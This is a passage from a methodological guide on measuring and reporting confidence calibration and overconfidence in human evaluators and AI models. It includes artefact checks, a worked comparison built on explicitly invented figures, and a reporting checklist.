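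*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports calibration, AUROC and the Brier score separately, which is good practice. But it subtracts the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, and readers have to reverse this before comparing its Brier scores with those in other studies.

The overconfidence score is the mean of confidence minus correctness across all answers, and the standard error of that mean gives its interval. The standard error has to allow for multiple answers from the same person and for related questions, and it tends to be too small when there are only a few groups. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common methods of analysing benchmarks may not quantify uncertainty accurately, and presents statistical models as a remedy.

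### Step 9: Check for artefacts

Olsson reviewed the problems with concluding from a positive overconfidence score that people overestimate their accuracy. His review also deals with format dependence. The checks below cover the main alternatives.†

Researchers should look at the raw distribution of confidence reports before interpreting any score, as Dai and Wang recommend. Many reports at 50% may mean "I don't know", and many at 95% may be a model's default. If respondents chose an answer and then rated their confidence on a 0–100 scale, researchers should also check how often answers rated below 50% were correct.

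The next step is to check the answer key. The Princeton researchers found that marking errors distorted measures of calibration especially badly, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known errors, the models' confidence predicted success better in almost every case. For example, if a model gives 95% confidence for every answer and gets 95% right, but 4% of the keys are wrong, its measured accuracy drops to about 91% and it appears overconfident by about four points.

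The procedure also includes a check on whether overconfidence varies with question difficulty. Splitting the questions into two sets, as described earlier, prevents luck from creating a hard-easy effect. Researchers can also plot the overconfidence score against mean confidence instead of accuracy, because luck affects mean confidence less. When Juslin and colleagues did this with the studies in their review, the score did not reliably rise or fall with confidence, even though it fell steeply as accuracy rose.

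For no-choice reports, compare the average ratings of the two opposite answers to see whether respondents favour whichever one is stated. Repeat some questions to estimate response error, and average the repeated reports before folding them. Finally, calculate the Brier score before and after folding. If the scores differ, the conversion contains a mistake.

### A comparison of evaluators and a model

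Suppose evaluators answer two-option questions on a half-range scale and have an overconfidence score of +8 percentage points. A model gives no-choice reports on the same questions, and its folded score is +10. The model looks more overconfident by two points. The researchers then have both the evaluators and the model use both formats, with these invented results:

| | Half range | Folded full range | Change |
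|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | +8 (76% confident, 68% right) | +13 (78% confident, 65% right) | +5 |
| Model | +9 (89% confident, 80% right) | +10 (90% confident, 80% right) | +1 |
| More overconfident | Model, by 1 point | Evaluators, by 3 points | |

The ranking depends on the format. The original comparison used the evaluators' lower score and the model's higher one, so it did not show that the evaluators do worse than the model when both give no-choice reports. Averaging the two formats would put the evaluators one point ahead, but that lead would depend on the arbitrary decision to weight them equally.

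If the question is how well each judges its own answers, the half-range row of results is the relevant one, and the scores are nearly equal. If people will use the probabilities without choosing an answer first, the folded scores are more relevant. For trust in a stated claim, neither comparison is enough, and the researchers should report the unfolded gap.†

Three of the evaluators' five extra points of overconfidence come from lower accuracy and two from higher confidence. Response error could produce this pattern. The gap may only mean that the model's reports are more consistent, which the researchers could test by averaging repeated no-choice reports.

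The reversal also needs its own test. With 1,600 independent judgments per score and an SD of 0.45, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points for one score and ±3.1 for the difference between two. The format raised the evaluators' score by four points more than the model's, but the interval for this four-point difference is ±4.4 points, so chance could explain it. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take almost 4,000 independent judgments per score, or fewer if both formats used the same questions and the answers were correlated.

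The scores also come from different levels of accuracy. A half-range score can lie between −18 and +32 at 68% accuracy, and between −30 and +20 at 80%. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives the scores without the accuracy.

### Step 10: Report the results

The checklist uses the evaluators' half-range results as an example and assumes that 40 people answered 40 questions each.† With a ρ of 0.05, the interval for their score widens from ±2.2 to ±3.8 points. Figures that did not appear in the comparison are also invented.

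| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The full question and instructions, including the steps, labels and whether a choice came first | "Choose the answer you think is more likely to be correct. Then give the probability that your choice is correct, from 50% to 100%." |
| Sample | People or model version, questions, groups of related questions, and repeats | 40 people, 40 unrelated questions, no repeats |
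| Raw distribution | A count of every number before conversion, with refusals and invalid reports | Counts for all 1,600 reports, none invalid |
| Shares at 50% and 100% | Both shares, plus the share at 0% on a full-range scale | 22% and 18% |
| Conversion | The rule, and the treatment of ties and missing reports | None |
| Accuracy | The proportion right and the chance floor | 68%, with a floor of 50% |
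| Mean confidence | Confidence in the chosen answers, after any folding | 76% |
| Overconfidence | The score with its 95% interval, and how the interval allows for repeated people and questions | +8 points (+4 to +12), grouped by person |
| Brier score | The score and which version it is | 0.209, single-event version |
| Discrimination | The measure, and whether folding came first | AUROC 0.66, no folding |
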